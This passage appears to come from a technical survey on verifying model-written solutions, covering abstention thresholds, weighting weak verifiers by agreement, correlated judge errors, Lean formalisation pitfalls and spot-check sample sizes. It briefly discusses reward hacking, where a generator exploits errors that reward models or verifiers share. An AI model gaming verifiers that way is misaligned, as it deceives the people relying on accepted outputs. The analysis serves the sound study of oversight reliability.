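Users usually care more about the share of accepted solutions that are wrong than about the true negative rate (TNR). Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tested procedures that look for a threshold that keeps this share below a target with 90% confidence. If a procedure finds no such threshold, the system accepts nothing.

The test used 37,000 graded solutions from seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 67 to 158 labelled problems per model for calibration. The verifiers were simple signals, such as the generator's token probabilities or a linear classifier on its internal activations. PRMs and generative verifiers might do better.

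With so few labels, the procedure often has to abstain. To show with 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted solutions are wrong, it needs at least 22 accepted solutions with no errors, because 0.9²² is just under 10%. Searching among 20 thresholds raises the minimum to 51.

Frequent abstention can make the guarantee misleading. In one simulation, the standard procedure found a threshold in only 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds broke the target, most of them only slightly. The procedure still failed in about 0.3% of all trials, well within the permitted 10%, because when it finds no threshold it accepts nothing, which counts as success. A developer who acts on a threshold therefore needs to know how often the procedure finds one.

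Balaji's improved procedure fixes the candidate thresholds in advance and starts with one that accepts enough solutions to pass. When the target error rate was three quarters of each model's usual rate, the procedure raised the average share of accepted solutions from 5% to 16%.

To test distribution shift, Balaji calibrated the thresholds for accepting solutions on GSM8K and applied them to questions on science, common sense and logic. The target error rate was the model's own error rate on GSM8K. In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, verifier and new task, the model's overall error rate on the new task was above the target. The error rate among accepted solutions also exceeded the target in 40 of those 45, but in none of the other 27. Across all 72, the median error rate among accepted solutions was 94% of the overall error rate on the task, so the verifiers did little to lower it.

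Selection caused a similar problem. When the verifier chose among 32 solutions, the error rate among accepted solutions was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of the four cases where the procedure found a threshold often enough to measure. Recalibrating on selected solutions restored the guarantee, but the system then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions on average in three of the four main cases.

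### Weighting weak verifiers by their agreement

If a verifier can't detect when its judgments are unreliable, a developer can compare them with those of other verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which combines many reward models and language-model judges. The "gap" in the title is the coverage shortfall defined earlier.

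Weaver gives accurate verifiers more weight, and it estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree. A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong solutions, and let *m* be twice its accuracy minus 1. If verifiers *i* and *j* make independent mistakes and agree on a share *A*ᵢⱼ of solutions, then

2*A*ᵢⱼ − 1 = *m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ.

Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58%, and 2 and 3 agree 56%. The three products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so *m*₁² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. If all three verifiers are better than chance, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 60%.

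The best weight for a verifier's verdict is the log-odds of its accuracy. For three verifiers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, the weights are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4. If half of all solutions are correct and only the first verifier accepts a particular one, that solution is 60% likely to be correct, but a majority vote would reject it.

The real method estimates each verifier's accuracy separately for correct and wrong solutions. This requires the overall share of correct solutions, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated from labels on 1% of each dataset, or about 5 to 10 problems. They also discarded very weak verifiers.

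With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and verifiers of similar size or smaller, Weaver outperformed an unweighted average of the verifiers' scores by 17.1% and majority voting by 13.5%. Its average accuracy was 87.7%. The Weaver paper describes this as matching OpenAI's o3-mini, but gives o3-mini's average as 86.7% in one place and 88.2% in another.

Because Weaver needs so few labels, a developer can estimate new weights for each new kind of problem. This makes it useful under distribution shift if some of its verifiers still work on the new problems. To save computation, Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate the ensemble. It retained 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy with 0.03% of the verification computation, but it is a learned verifier with fixed training data, so it could be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

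The method's main weakness is that verifiers can make the same mistakes. In the simplified version, suppose verifier 1 is 90% accurate, and verifiers 2 and 3 are each only 60% accurate but always give the same verdict. Verifier 1 agrees with each of them 58% of the time, and they agree with each other 100% of the time. The formula therefore estimates that verifiers 2 and 3 are 100% accurate and verifier 1 is only 58% accurate.

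### What nine judges are worth

Shared mistakes also weaken a simple majority vote. Suppose every verifier accepts 20% of wrong solutions. In the correlated case below, all the verifiers share a single verdict on 39.1% of wrong solutions and judge the rest independently, so the correlation between any two verifiers' errors is 0.391.

| Verifiers voting | Wrong solutions accepted, independent errors | Wrong solutions accepted, correlated errors |
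|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 7.8% |

The correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the study behind Gupta and Joshi's estimate for frontier judges. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each pair, Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct.

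With *k* judges and an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

For nine judges with an error correlation of φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

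Some of this overlap may come from the task, because people often disagree about such sentences. But even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, they provided 2.0. Neither task involves checking a long solution, so the figure for proofs could differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.51 effective votes for ten open models.

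Mixing model families helped very little. The average error correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.44 within them, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. This weakens the case for choosing a verifier from another family, although Lu and colleagues found that doing so helped when models checked solutions.

Apart from one unstable method, more sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on all four datasets, but a developer would need labels to identify that judge.

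Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. If one of five models scores a bad solution at 0.9 and the others score it at 0.2, the average is only 0.34. If all five score it at 0.9, the average is also 0.9, and the generator can still exploit the error. Models with similar training data are likely to share errors on inputs that none of them has seen.

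### Formal proofs

A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids these problems because it applies fixed rules instead of learning from examples. If the checker has no bugs and an accepted proof adds no axioms of its own, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions, even if the proof came from a model trained to get past the checker. Under those conditions, a change in the problems or the generator can't cause a false positive.

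The difficulty returns when someone translates an ordinary problem into a formal statement. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers *n* that satisfy *n* − 5 = 0. There is only one, *n* = 5. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A careless translation therefore has six solutions, 0 through 5, and Lean will accept a correct proof that there are six.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults. Some statements were vacuous, so proving them showed nothing, and others were impossible to prove. Gupta and Joshi also describe a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. Since Lean's check is sound, most of the errors must come from the translation or from mistakes in the answer key.

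An imperfect translation can still be useful in training. When the same system checked answers that a model had chosen by majority vote, the resulting rewards worked about as well as an answer key, with average scores over nine benchmarks of 35.40 for the checked answers and 35.56 for the answer key. Training can average out mistakes, but a user who relies on one theorem needs to know whether that statement is right.

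On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and presented them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many, but not all, come with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, an expert can skip the proof and check whether the formal theorem and its definitions express the claimed result. These are usually much shorter than the proof, although research definitions can also be hard to translate into Lean. Without a Lean proof, someone has to follow the whole argument. Learned verifiers can help, but GPT-5.5 missed at least a third of the known errors in Barkallah and colleagues' test on research proofs.

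Experts could also estimate the error rate among manuscripts without formal proofs by checking a random sample. If they found no serious errors in a sample of 59, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the whole group were faulty, though they wouldn't know which ones.

### How many solutions should experts check?

Regular spot checks can show whether a verifier has become less reliable. Suppose its TNR was 90% before deployment, and the developer wants to notice a fall to 70%. Experts grade randomly chosen solutions until they have found 33 wrong ones, and the developer raises an alarm if the verifier accepted seven or more of these. The chance of a false alarm is 4% if the TNR is still 90%, and the chance of detecting a fall to 70% is 91%.

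Detecting smaller falls requires much larger samples. The figures in the table are for a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and a detection rate of about 90%. They assume that one solution in five is wrong and that grading takes 90 minutes, the average for Hard2Verify.

| TNR falls from 90% to | Wrong solutions needed | Solutions to grade | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | About 380 | 1,900 | 2,850 |
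| 80% | About 110 | 550 | 825 |
| 70% | 33 | 165 | 248 |
| 50% | 12 | 60 | 90 |

Most of the effort goes into finding wrong solutions. Experts could save time by planting errors in correct solutions, but planted errors may be easier to catch than natural errors.

Reading only accepted solutions doesn't save much work. If the generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier's TPR is 90%, a fall in TNR from 90% to 70% raises the share of accepted solutions that are wrong from 2.7% to 7.7%. Detecting that rise takes about 170 accepted solutions, almost as many as before. The share could also rise because the generator got worse, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

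The sample has to include solutions with high scores. If experts see only the doubtful cases the verifier passes to them, they will miss confident mistakes like those in the opening example. In a system that uses best-of-N, the sample should come from the selected solutions, since users receive those.

Repeating the test also produces more false alarms. A developer who runs the 33-solution test every month has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the verifier never changes. Checking a second random sample after each alarm would rule out most of these without adding much to the annual cost.
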